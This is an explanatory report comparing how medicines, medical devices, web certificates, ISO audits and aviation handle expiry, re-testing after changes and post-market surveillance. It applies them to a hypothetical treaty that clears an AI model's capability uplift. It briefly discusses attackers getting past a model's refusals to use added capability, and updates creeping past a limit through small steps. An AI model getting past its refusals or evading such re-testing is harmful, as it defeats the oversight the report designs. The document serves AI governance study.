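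A notified body could still put an end date on a certificate where it had justified grounds, such as clinical data that the manufacturer has yet to deliver, as Mondaq's *From Complexity to Clarity* explains. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects such end dates only in exceptional cases. This would resemble the medicines reform, in which unlimited validity becomes normal but an approval with a known gap in its evidence can carry an end date. Under the same principle, an uplift clearance that rested on a small trial or a few days of access to the model would get a short term.

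Nobody has yet set how often a "periodic" review must take place. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) that someone, perhaps the group that coordinates national device authorities, would have to decide. A thorough review every three years would be stricter than the present system, while a brief one every ten years would amount to permanent certification.

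The case for ending recertification rests largely on cost. The Commission estimates that its whole package of simplification measures, of which ending recertification is only one part, would save more than €3 billion a year. In 2023, manufacturers' associations had demanded an end to the five-year cycle. CED (2026), from the Council of European Dentists, also describes recertification as costly and bureaucratic, and dentists use devices as well as paying for them. The Commission also argues on safety grounds that a small manufacturer may stop selling a useful device if renewing its certificate costs too much.

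The evidence about safety is thinner. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, citing a lack of viable alternatives to the measures and reasons of timing and efficiency. It did evaluate the existing rules and invite comments. Of the 427 submissions it received, 260 came from companies and business associations and only one from a consumer organisation. The people who pay for renewals were therefore much better represented than the people renewals may protect, though this doesn't show that the respondents were wrong about the burden.

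The same proposal would weaken some of the supervision meant to replace recertification. Where a device has shown no safety problems, notified bodies would audit its manufacturer only every two years. They would stop routinely sampling technical files during surveillance and would make unannounced visits only when they had a specific reason. Each change may be reasonable for a simple, well-known product, but together they make it less likely that anyone will find evidence that justifies a suspension.

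Critics have focused on this loss of independent checking. On 3 December 2026, the German inspection association TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, and said that the Parliament's health committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety. Some of the association's members are notified bodies, so they would lose business from the reform, but they also see manufacturers' files, which few other critics do.

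A dispute over pesticides raises the same objection more sharply. The Commission has proposed to remove the time limits on EU approvals of the active substances in pesticides. *Legal Opinion Food and Feed Safety Omnibus* (January 2026), published by the consumer campaign group foodwatch, argues that the authorities' other powers, including a power to open a review at any time, would not make up for the loss of periodic review. The objection is plausible for devices too, because renewal requires the manufacturer to collect evidence by a known date. If officials only had the power to open a review, nobody would have to do anything until an official had grounds to use it.

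The health committee adopted its position on the device reform on the same day as the TÜV statement, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. A Romanian news report on the vote, caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, mentions no move to restore the five-year limit. The committee wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier assessments and audits, and wants stronger surveillance of devices containing harmful substances such as carcinogens. The full Parliament was due to vote in the session of 14 to 17 December and could then begin negotiations with the Council. The UK government expects the EU to adopt the law in the second quarter of 2027.

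### Web certificates: a shorter life every time

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the standard that encrypts the connection between a website and a visitor's browser. The website presents a TLS certificate, a digital file showing that a trusted issuer has checked who controls the site's domain name, so that the browser does not connect to an impostor. The browser warns the visitor if the certificate's end date has passed.

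The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser companies, sets the rules for these certificates. Its early rules allowed them to last 60 months. By 2025 the maximum was 398 days, and that April the Forum voted to shorten it in stages. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the new limits as 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* confirms that the 200-day limit is already in force.

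The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. One is that a certificate records facts as they stood on the day of issue, and those facts change over time. If a company sells its domain name, it may still hold a valid certificate and could use it to impersonate the new owner's website. Another reason is that issuers sometimes make mistakes, and a shorter lifetime limits how long a faulty certificate can do harm.

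#### Why withdrawal fails

Neither reason would matter much if issuers could reliably cancel bad certificates early, which the industry calls revocation. The rules already require issuers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain circumstances. But revocation protects a visitor only if someone notices the problem, the issuer acts, and the visitor's browser receives the revocation information.

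Revocation can fail at each stage. The CA/Browser Forum reports that issuers do not consistently revoke on time even when they know exactly which certificates are affected. Browsers must query a separate service to learn whether a certificate has been revoked, and one web page may require dozens of these queries. The service may be slow or fail to respond, and the checks also raise privacy concerns. By contrast, a browser can check an end date by itself, a form of enforcement the Forum calls "incredibly reliable".

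Even a deliberate withdrawal can be hard to carry out. In July 2024, DigiCert, a large issuer, discovered a flaw in one of the ways it had checked control of domains and had to revoke about 83,000 certificates within 24 hours. Many customers could not replace theirs in time, and an abrupt revocation could have taken their services offline. One customer obtained a temporary court order against the revocation, and DigiCert gave some of them several more days.

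The rules apply this reasoning most strongly to short-lived certificates, which last about a week. Issuers don't have to revoke a faulty one, because it will expire almost as soon as anyone could cancel it.

#### Fresh certificates need fresh evidence

The ballot also shortens the time an issuer may rely on an old check. Under the old rules, an issuer could reuse evidence that a customer controlled a domain for up to 398 days, then issue a certificate that lasted another 398. By the time that certificate expired, the check could be 796 days old. From March 2029, an issuer may reuse a domain check for only 10 days and a certificate may last only 47, so the maximum age falls to 57 days. If the Forum had shortened certificates without changing the reuse limit, the maximum would have fallen only to 445 days.

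A treaty on AI uplift would need the same two limits. Suppose State A renews M's clearance every twelve months but may rely on any test from the previous three years. In the last month of a renewed term, State B could be relying on a test nearly four years old, even though the finding had been renewed within the past year. Each renewed finding would therefore have to give the dates of both the renewal and the model's last test.

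#### What makes short terms bearable

Website operators can accept a 47-day limit because software can do the renewing. A program on the server requests a new certificate, proves control of the domain by answering a technical challenge, and installs the certificate. An operator who renews monthly has at least 16 days to fix a failed renewal before the old certificate expires. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, written for DigiCert, concludes that the new limit makes automation essential. DigiCert has an interest in that conclusion because it sells products for managing certificates, but it's difficult to see how a large organisation could replace thousands of certificates by hand every month.

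In the Forum's vote, 25 of the 30 participating issuers were in favour, five abstained and none was against. All four browser companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted yes. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, called the final step from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, an article by the certificate vendor AppViewX, quotes TWCA's concern that operators who fail to automate might give up encryption and return to plain HTTP. Browsers display a milder warning for an unencrypted site than for one whose certificate has expired, so an operator might prefer the less secure option.

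A similar worry to TWCA's applies to a treaty. If renewals came due faster than an authority could complete them, a state might stop submitting its models or leave the treaty, and other states would then learn less than they would from a slower schedule. This is a guess about how states would behave, just as TWCA's is a guess about website operators, but a treaty body has no equivalent of the browser warning to discourage states from doing this.

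### Management systems: yearly visits inside a three-year term

Certification of how an organisation works falls between five-year and monthly renewal. Companies can have their quality or information-security procedures certified under standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets rules for the firms that issue the certificates.

The certification cycle lasts three years. The certifier first audits the organisation's documents and readiness, then its practice. If the organisation passes, the certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once in each of the next two calendar years. These audits sample only part of the system, but they always cover complaints, changes and the correction of earlier faults. Before the three years are up, the certifier audits the whole system again.

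ISO/IEC 17021-1 also handles late renewals more carefully than the device rules do. If the certifier has not finished the new audit by the end date, the certificate expires. The certifier can restore it within six months by completing the outstanding work. After that, it must repeat at least the second stage of the original audit. The new end date is based on the old cycle, so neither side gains time by delaying.

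An auditor who issues one of these certificates confirms that a developer has sound procedures for testing its models, but not that any particular model is safe. The organisations being audited also pay the certifiers, which gives the certifiers a reason to keep them satisfied. A national authority that tested M itself would avoid the first problem, but it might still have a reason to keep M's developer satisfied, since the developer could be one of the largest companies in State A.

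A fixed schedule could still be useful. An authority could run cheap automated tests on M every year, with current tools and token budgets, and a full trial with human participants every third year. The yearly tests would not measure uplift directly, but they could show that M's abilities had risen enough to cast doubt on the last trial's result. The authority would then bring the next trial forward.

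### Four differences that decide whether expiry works

| Scheme | Longest term | What renewal examines | If renewal is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines, present rules | Five years once, then usually unlimited | Benefits and risks, from the whole file | The company must apply nine months early |
| EU medicines with conditional authorisation | One year | Progress on promised studies | Stays valid until the Commission decides |
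| EU medical devices, present rules | Five years | The device, experience of its use, and current knowledge | Certificate lapses, unless lawmakers extend it |
| ISO management systems | Three years, with yearly audits | The whole management system | Lapses, but the certifier can restore it within six months |
| TLS certificates from March 2029 | 47 days | Control of the domain name | Browsers warn visitors |

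**The work a renewal takes** is the most obvious difference. A server can prove control of a domain in seconds, while a notified body needs specialists to read a technical file. The work of renewing an uplift finding also varies widely. An authority can rerun an automated cyber benchmark in days, but the biology trial by Hong and colleagues ran for 58 days, so a finding valid for 47 days would expire before a trial of that length could renew it.

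Medicine authorisations and TLS certificates also age differently. Doctors learn more about a medicine as patients take it, so an old authorisation can be better founded than a new one. A TLS certificate becomes less trustworthy each day after it is issued. A finding that clears a model is more like the certificate, because attackers and testers keep finding better ways to use the same model. Better elicitation seems likely to undermine cyber findings faster than biological ones, so the case for a short validity period is stronger for cyber.

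Whether withdrawal works depends on who has to act and who has to be told. The European Commission can suspend a medicine across the whole EU, and it has to reach only one company and a controlled chain of wholesalers and pharmacies. Issuers of web certificates have to reach billions of browsers. Under a treaty, the obstacle would be that State A has to withdraw clearance from a model made by its own industry, perhaps after an embarrassing failure of its own tests, and then tell its rival, State B. The CA/Browser Forum values expiry because it takes effect "independent of any additional action by any involved stakeholder", and State B would value it for the same reason.

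Expiry, however, can do no more to the model itself than withdrawal could. If M is an open-weight model, copies that people have already downloaded will keep working after its clearance lapses, and will give their users as much help as before. After the lapse, State B would know to stop counting M as compliant, and companies in State A might have to stop offering M as a service if the treaty required that.

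**Who bears the consequences of a late review** may be the hardest of these differences for a treaty to settle. A website operator who forgets to renew suffers from their own mistake, but a device manufacturer can apply on time and still lose its certificate because a notified body has a backlog, and patients may suffer too. That is why lawmakers extended the device deadlines, and why a conditional medicine stays authorised while the Commission decides on renewal.

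Neither solution transfers easily. If M's clearance stayed valid until State A's authority reached a decision, State A could keep M cleared for years by not deciding. If the clearance lapsed on its expiry date, a developer that had done everything right could lose its market because the authority was short-staffed, and State A would press the other parties for a general extension.

The treaty could instead allow a limited grace period. If M's developer applied by month 8, the clearance might continue until month 15 at the latest, and State A would have to mark it "renewal pending" from month 12. State B would then know that the finding was overdue for renewal and that it could disregard the finding after month 15 without proving anything.

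State B would also need to know why a clearance had lapsed. M's developer might have retired the model and not applied for renewal, the authority might have run out of time, or the new test might have put the upper end of the interval above 2. Only the last would be evidence that M breached the limit, but State B couldn't tell which had happened if the finding disappeared from a list.

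## Re-testing when the model changes

A validity period ends on the same date whether or not the model changes. If the developer retrains M in month 2, State B may have to wait until month 12 for a finding about the new version. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and medical software therefore also require new assessments when a product changes. To apply such a rule, they need a way to recognise a material change, one large enough that the earlier finding no longer covers the product.

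### Grading the change

EU rules sort changes to an authorised medicine by how much they could affect its quality, safety or efficacy. A type IA change, such as a new company address, has little or no effect, so the company makes it and tells the regulator afterwards. For a type IB change, the company notifies the regulator, waits 30 days, and may go ahead if the regulator raises no objection. A type II change, such as adding a new disease to the medicine's approved uses, could have a significant effect, so the regulator must approve it first. A new strength or route of administration goes through much the same assessment as a new medicine.

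A change that the rules don't list counts as type IB by default. The company proposes the grade, but the regulator can raise it to type II.

Aviation authorities class design changes as minor or major. Under US rules, a change to a certified aircraft design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must show that the altered design meets the safety rules before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves it. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

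A separate US rule determines which safety standards a modified aircraft must meet. Manufacturers can often keep to the standards in force when the FAA first certified the aircraft, but they must generally meet the current ones if the change is "significant". One sign of a significant change is that the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. This criterion would suit M, because State A's finding rests on assumptions about particular users, tools and token budgets.

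A graded scheme might let M's developer redesign the billing page and report it later, or not at all. The developer would have to announce a round of refusal training in advance, because even training aimed only at safety changes the parameters and can have side effects. It would need approval before training M further on biology papers or connecting it to laboratory software. Any change the scheme didn't list would also require advance notice.

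A drug company usually knows what it has changed, and an engineer can compare two versions of ordinary software line by line to see which functions differ. But retraining a language model can alter billions of parameters at once, and nobody can tell from them which abilities have grown. A developer can describe what it did to M but has to test M to learn how M's abilities changed.

### Who must prove that nothing important changed

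DO-330 is an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software. If a tool runs tests that an engineer would otherwise run, a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the aircraft. Engineers therefore have to "qualify" the tool by producing evidence that they can rely on its output. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) proposes the standard as a model for AI governance and describes three situations in which a company wants to reuse a qualified tool.

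If the tool, its requirements, its qualification level, its supporting records and its operating environment are all unchanged, the qualification stands. If only the environment has changed, the qualification stands provided the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, but an impact analysis can limit the work to the parts the change affects.

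Zietsman points out that after a change of environment, a tool's old qualification lapses unless the applicant makes the case for keeping it. The certifier does not have to show that the tool has become unreliable. Even a tiny alteration requires requalification if it affects what the tool's output proves.

For M, new parameters would be a change to the tool. If those parameters came from training only on computer code, State A might, after an impact analysis, repeat the cyber tests in full and run only quick screening tests in biology. New software around an unchanged M would be a change of environment. The developer would then have to show that M gives no more help with the new software than with the old, which covers part of the elicitation problem. If M were an open-weight model, users could build any environment they chose, and no developer could show that all those environments were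 equivalent.

Zietsman acknowledges that the comparison with aviation has limits. He calls his use of DO-330 a structural analogy and notes that Europe's aviation regulator has found that older certification methods break down for neural networks. He applies the analogy only to the documents that govern AI systems, because a document stays the same until someone edits it.

### Approving changes in advance

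In the United States, a company that alters a medical device must usually apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule is a poor fit for software that improves through regular retraining, so in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software two years later.

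In a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for each one, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Each protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the scores the new version must reach. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change the plan describes without a new application if it follows the protocol and the new version passes. Any other significant change needs a new application.

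For example, the plan for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. On a fixed set of test scans, the new version would have to catch at least as many strokes as the approved one and raise no more false alarms. If it misses more strokes, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

Zietsman calls these plans the closest thing in any sector to a document that states when it stops being valid. He describes them as required, but manufacturers can choose whether to submit one.

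Under a plan for M, the developer would have to show that a new version is not better at the prohibited tasks, whereas the maker of stroke software has to show that a new version is not worse. The plan could permit work on speed, new languages and refusals. For each update, the developer would run the agreed screening tests with the safeguards off and hold the release if the score rose by more than the plan allowed.

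The plan would also help State B, which could read it when State A first cleared M and later check a log of updates against it without seeing the parameters. But the plan would protect State B only against risks that the screening tests could detect. A medical device's stated purpose limits what its maker must test, whereas a general-purpose model might gain an ability that nobody listed. The test that every update had to pass would therefore matter more than the list of permitted changes.

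### What AI rules require now

Existing AI rules impose some duties on a schedule and others after a change. The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these companies. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier* (2026).

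| Rule | By calendar | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 43 and 44) | Certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products, four for other listed uses | New assessment after a "substantial modification" |
| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Updated report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions; yearly review of the company's framework | Full reassessment before the release of a deliberate change that undermines the earlier safety case |
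| California's SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach) | Yearly review of the framework; summaries of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Public report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yearly report by each designated verifier on its own methods | No duty to re-test a model |
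| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Risk Report every three to six months | Published discussion if a newly released model is significantly more capable than those in the last report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | No fixed interval | Assessment of any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a risk threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
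| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (2025) | Regular evaluations, no fixed interval | Further assessment if a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |

The two articles of the AI Act most resemble the medicine and device rules, but they would not cover M. They cover high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or certain biometric systems, and those duties do not apply yet. Article 43 also resembles a predetermined change control plan. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

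#### The EU Code

The Code applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and large-scale cyber attacks. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter as a whole goes far beyond current industry practice.

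The Code's examples of such grounds cover most of the ways an uplift finding becomes outdated. One is a change in the model's capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use. Another is a serious incident or near miss, even one that involved only a similar model. A third is a material improvement in evaluation methods, which would cover cases like GPT-4 Turbo's. The list does not mention a change in what people can do without the model, such as instructions disappearing from the web, though a general clause about inaccurate assessments could cover it.

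If a company deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish a full reassessment before it makes the change available. For every other cause, the only deadline is "a reasonable amount of time".

The six-month rule is a weaker safeguard than it appears. It applies only to a company's most capable models on the market, so it would stop covering M once the developer released something clearly stronger, even if thousands of people still used M. A company can also skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and computing it can draw on) have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is as safe as one that has already passed.

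The exception for unchanged models removes their scheduled check, even though new elicitation methods are most likely to surprise a company when its model hasn't changed. The company would still have to update its report if it learned of such methods, but it would not have to look for them by any fixed date.

#### American states

SB 53 largely lets developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it makes that decision. This at least lets outsiders compare what a developer does with what it said it would do. Ziosi says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

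Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 adds "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, and developers do not have to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to release a model.

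An earlier version of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the Attorney General designate certifying bodies for renewable three-year terms. Those bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. The law that Newsom signed includes none of this. Verifiers must report every year, but only on their methods, funding and independence, so a model audited in 2028 could go without a second audit indefinitely.

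#### Developers' frameworks

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies covered when or how often the company would evaluate its models. Those from Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

The early frameworks tied re-testing to increases in computing power. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and also every three months. OpenAI's first draft of its Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for testing after every doubling. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, set the interval at a sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

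These triggers are no longer used. They let a company calculate in advance when the next test was due, but they measured what went into a model, and much of the later improvement came from extra training after the main run and from more computing at the time of use. Current frameworks mostly base re-testing on whether a model has become materially more capable, which is closer to what matters but leaves more to the company's judgment. The EU Code still mentions training compute as one of several possible triggers for lighter tests.

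Some thresholds also make one kind of re-test unnecessary. METR quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, which measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's equivalent uses a baseline without generative AI. A change in what people can find today would not undermine a finding under either threshold. However, the finding gradually stops measuring how much a model adds to the help people can already get.

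#### Do any of these rules state when they go stale?

Zietsman claims that "No current AI governance instrument carries a P7-compliant staleness declaration." P7, the last of seven principles in his scoring system for governance documents, requires a document to state which events end its validity, how long it lasts if none of them happens, and who has to start the review. He had AI models score 34 governance files, and all of them got zero on this principle.

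The claim is wrong about AI governance in general. Under the Code, a Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. The Code also sets a six-month update interval for the most capable models and makes the company responsible for the update. These provisions cover Zietsman's three elements, but his survey of nine sectors does not discuss the Code. A certificate under Article 44 also has an end date.

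The claim holds up better for the files Zietsman examined. He mainly studies documents such as system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, and nothing in the table requires a system prompt to carry an end date. His sample is small, and he admits that using his own scoring system to find a gap is somewhat circular. But the score of zero depends little on fine judgments, because a file either mentions an end date or trigger or it doesn't.

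He is also largely right about the burden of proof. Under DO-330, a changed tool loses its qualification unless the applicant makes the case for keeping it, whereas under the Code a report stands until the company has reasonable grounds to doubt it. A company that tests less will find fewer grounds. Martino Lena similarly criticises the Code for specifying the steps at which companies must disclose information but letting them define what is relevant. The Code does put the burden on a company that claims a new model is as safe as an older one, which must justify the comparison in its report.

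### Showing that an update is equivalent

Suppose the treaty requires State A to decide whether the month 0 finding still covers an update to M. A full trial with novices would take months, so the authority uses 200 screening tasks that a computer can mark. Version 1 of M solves 60 of them (30%), and the update solves 72 (36%).

The observed gain is 6 points, but another set of 200 tasks would have given a somewhat different figure. If the two scores come from independent samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is:

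√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 200) ≈ 0.047

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, either side of 6 points, so it runs from about −3 to +15.

The developer could truthfully say the update showed no statistically significant increase, because the interval includes zero. State B would learn little from that, and the standard would reward developers for running small tests, which rarely show a significant increase.

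An equivalence test reverses the question. Before seeing any scores, the authority sets a margin, the largest increase it is willing to ignore. It accepts the update as equivalent only if the whole interval lies below the margin. With a margin of 10 points the update fails, because the true gain could be as large as 15. (A fall in the score would not matter here, since the treaty is concerned only with models that give more help.)

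Failing the test means that the month 0 finding doesn't cover the new version, not that the update is dangerous. The authority then has to collect more evidence or run a full trial. The developer now has a reason to prefer a larger test, because a small one gives a wide interval that will probably cross the margin.

A test with 200 tasks is too small to be fair to the developer, because even an update with the same ability as version 1 would fail it about four times in ten. With about 1,060 tasks per version, an unchanged model would almost always pass, and an observed gain of 6 points would just fit under the margin.

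Running both versions on the same tasks can narrow the interval without adding tasks. If both versions solve 58 of the 200 tasks, version 1 alone solves another 2, and the update alone solves another 14, then the scores are still 30% and 36%, but the interval for the difference shrinks to between about 2 and 9.8 points. The update then passes the equivalence test, although it is clearly better than version 1, because the test requires only that the difference be small enough to ignore.

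The size of the margin depends on how screening scores relate to uplift. Nobody knows how many points on a screening test would move M from its upper estimate of 1.8 to the treaty's limit of 2. The authority could estimate this only after running several models through both the screening test and a trial with people. Until then, a 10-point margin would be a guess, and it should be narrower for a model that started close to the limit.

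The authority would also have to decide how to score refusals. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI counted them as successes when testing Astra's capabilities, reasoning that a model that declines may still be able to help. If State A counted them as failures instead, an update that was both more capable and more cautious than version 1 might score no higher, even though an attacker who got past the refusals could use the added capability.

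### Why many small updates need one fixed reference

An authority that compares each version only with the one before can test every update properly and still miss how far the model has moved from M. Suppose each update adds 3 points, the authority uses 2,000 tasks per version, and the margin is still 10 points.

| Version | Score | Gain over previous version, upper end of interval | Gain over version 1, upper end of interval |
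|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 36% | 6 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 39% | 6 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 42% | 6 points | 15 points |
| 6 | 45% | 6 points | 18 points |

Every version of M passes if it is compared with its predecessor, even though version 6 solves 50% more tasks than version 1, which State A cleared. If State A compares each version with version 1 instead, M fails at version 4 and State A has to run a new trial then.

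Medical researchers call this problem "biocreep". If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that barely works. The US law on predetermined change control plans for medical devices guards against something similar. A manufacturer that wants to show that a device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not a version later changed under a plan.

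American aviation rules also address accumulated changes. When the FAA judges whether a design change is significant, it must consider that change together with all previous relevant ones. This rule may not be enough on its own. Boeing got the 737 MAX approved in 2017 by amending a type certificate from 1967. After two fatal crashes, an international panel of aviation authorities recommended that regulators evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

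Among AI rules, the EU Code has the clearest fixed reference for comparing models. A company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, if the model's scores on short benchmarks exceed the reference model's by no more than a negligible margin of error, and if it knows of no difference likely to raise the risk materially. The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, which seems to prevent a company from clearing a series of models by comparing each one only with the model before it.

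Models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to consider their risks unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to assess the dependent model in full.

A fixed reference is not enough if the testers' methods have changed. Suppose that by month 18 better tools let version 1 solve 45% of the tasks instead of 30%, and that the latest update solves 47% with the same tools. The update is within 2 points of version 1, so it is equivalent. But both now score well above the 30% that version 1 scored when State A cleared it, so the original finding may no longer be true of either.

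The authority therefore needs two comparisons. First, it should compare the update's current score with version 1's score from month 0, and reopen the finding if the gap exceeds the margin. Second, it should re-test version 1 with current tools to separate the effect of the developer's changes from that of better elicitation. In this example, better elicitation accounts for 15 of the 17 points, so withdrawing the update would achieve almost nothing.

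The second comparison is possible only if someone still has version 1. The Code requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of a model and its evaluations, along with other documentation, for at least ten years after release, but does not require them to keep the parameters. A treaty could require the developer to preserve a sealed copy of each version that has been through a full trial, along with the test software, for as long as any later version relies on that trial's finding.

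If version 4 passed a full trial, the authority could use it as the new reference. If the trials were accurate, M could not gradually exceed the treaty's limit through a series of such resets, because each trial would compare uplift with the fixed limit of 2, not with an earlier version of M.

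## Surveillance after approval in medicines and devices

Testing a product after each change would not catch a fault it has had all along. Regulators often learn of a medicine's risks only years after approving it, through post-market surveillance, the systematic collection and review of evidence about a product after its release. The argument for ending the EU's five-year renewal of medicines depends on this surveillance working, so it matters which risks it catches and how quickly.

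### From one report to a new warning

A patient might develop a liver injury two months after starting a medicine for high blood pressure. If her doctor suspects the medicine, either of them can report the case to the national authority. A company that learns of a serious case has 15 days to pass it on. The reports go into EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. Regulators call them spontaneous reports because they depend on someone choosing to send them.

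The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) puts the number of reports about medicines on sale at nearly 1.8 million for that year alone. Nobody can read that many closely, so software first looks for medicines whose reports mention a particular reaction unusually often. Suppose the database holds these reports:

| | Reports naming liver injury | Reports naming only other reactions | Total |
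|---|---|---|---|
| The new medicine | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other medicines | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of the new medicine's reports that name the reaction with the same share for all other medicines:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (100/10,000) = 0.10 / 0.01 = 10

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) set the thresholds that many screens still use: at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the medicine and the reaction were unrelated, and chance alone produces a value above 4 about one time in 20. In this example, about 2.4 of the medicine's 200 reports would be expected to involve liver injury. The actual number is 20, which gives a chi-squared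 value of about 137, so the medicine easily meets all three thresholds. EudraVigilance uses a closely related measure, the reporting odds ratio, (a/b)/(c/d), which comes to 11 for these figures.

A PRR of 10 does not mean the medicine makes liver injury ten times as likely. The formula has no term for the number of patients, so the ratio would be the same whether 2,000 people had taken the medicine or 2 million. The ratio can also hide a real risk. If an older medicine became notorious for liver injury and doctors sent in 900 more reports of it, c would rise to 1,000 and the new medicine's PRR would drop to about 1.1, although the new medicine had not changed.

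Most combinations that pass the screen turn out not to be new risks. Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the UK. Between 1996 and 1998, 481 combinations of drug and reaction met the thresholds. About 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the disease being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation.

Some reactions are so serious, and so often caused by medicines, that regulators review them whatever the statistics show. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* describes a list of these "designated medical events" as a safety net.

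#### Clinical review

A reviewer then reads the individual cases, following the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017). The reviewer removes duplicates and checks whether the leaflet already mentions the reaction. The case for a causal link is stronger if the injury began after the patient started the medicine, improved when she stopped and returned when she started again, and if nothing else, such as hepatitis, explains it. It is also stronger if injuries are more common at higher doses.

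A signal is information that suggests a new or changed risk and is strong enough to justify investigation, but does not prove the risk. If the evidence justifies further analysis, the reviewer records the signal as validated. For a medicine with an EU-wide authorisation, a member of EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), should decide within 30 days whether the committee needs to take up the signal.

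PRAC can conclude that nobody needs to act for now, or ask the company for more data or a new study. It can also recommend a change to the leaflet, urgent restrictions on use, or a referral, which is a formal review that can end in the medicine's suspension or withdrawal. In the example, if PRAC found that the liver injury is rare and clears up when patients stop taking the medicine early, it would probably recommend a warning and regular blood tests.

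Urgent problems follow a faster procedure. A company that identifies a safety issue with a potentially major effect on patients must notify EMA and the national authorities within three working days, and regulators can impose restrictions before they finish their assessment.

In 2025, EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. PRAC assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, of which EMA had validated 33 and national authorities 27. EMA's 33 were roughly 3% of the potential signals it reviewed, though some were probably reviewed in one year and assessed in the next. About 85% of the 60 relied partly on EudraVigilance data, and the rest came entirely from other sources, such as clinical studies.

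Reviewers can reconsider a rejected signal. Under the GVP guideline, they refute a signal if they cannot establish a causal link "at that point in time", and organisations must keep a record of each decision and the reasons for it. If ten more cases arrive a year later, the next reviewer can see why the earlier evidence was insufficient.

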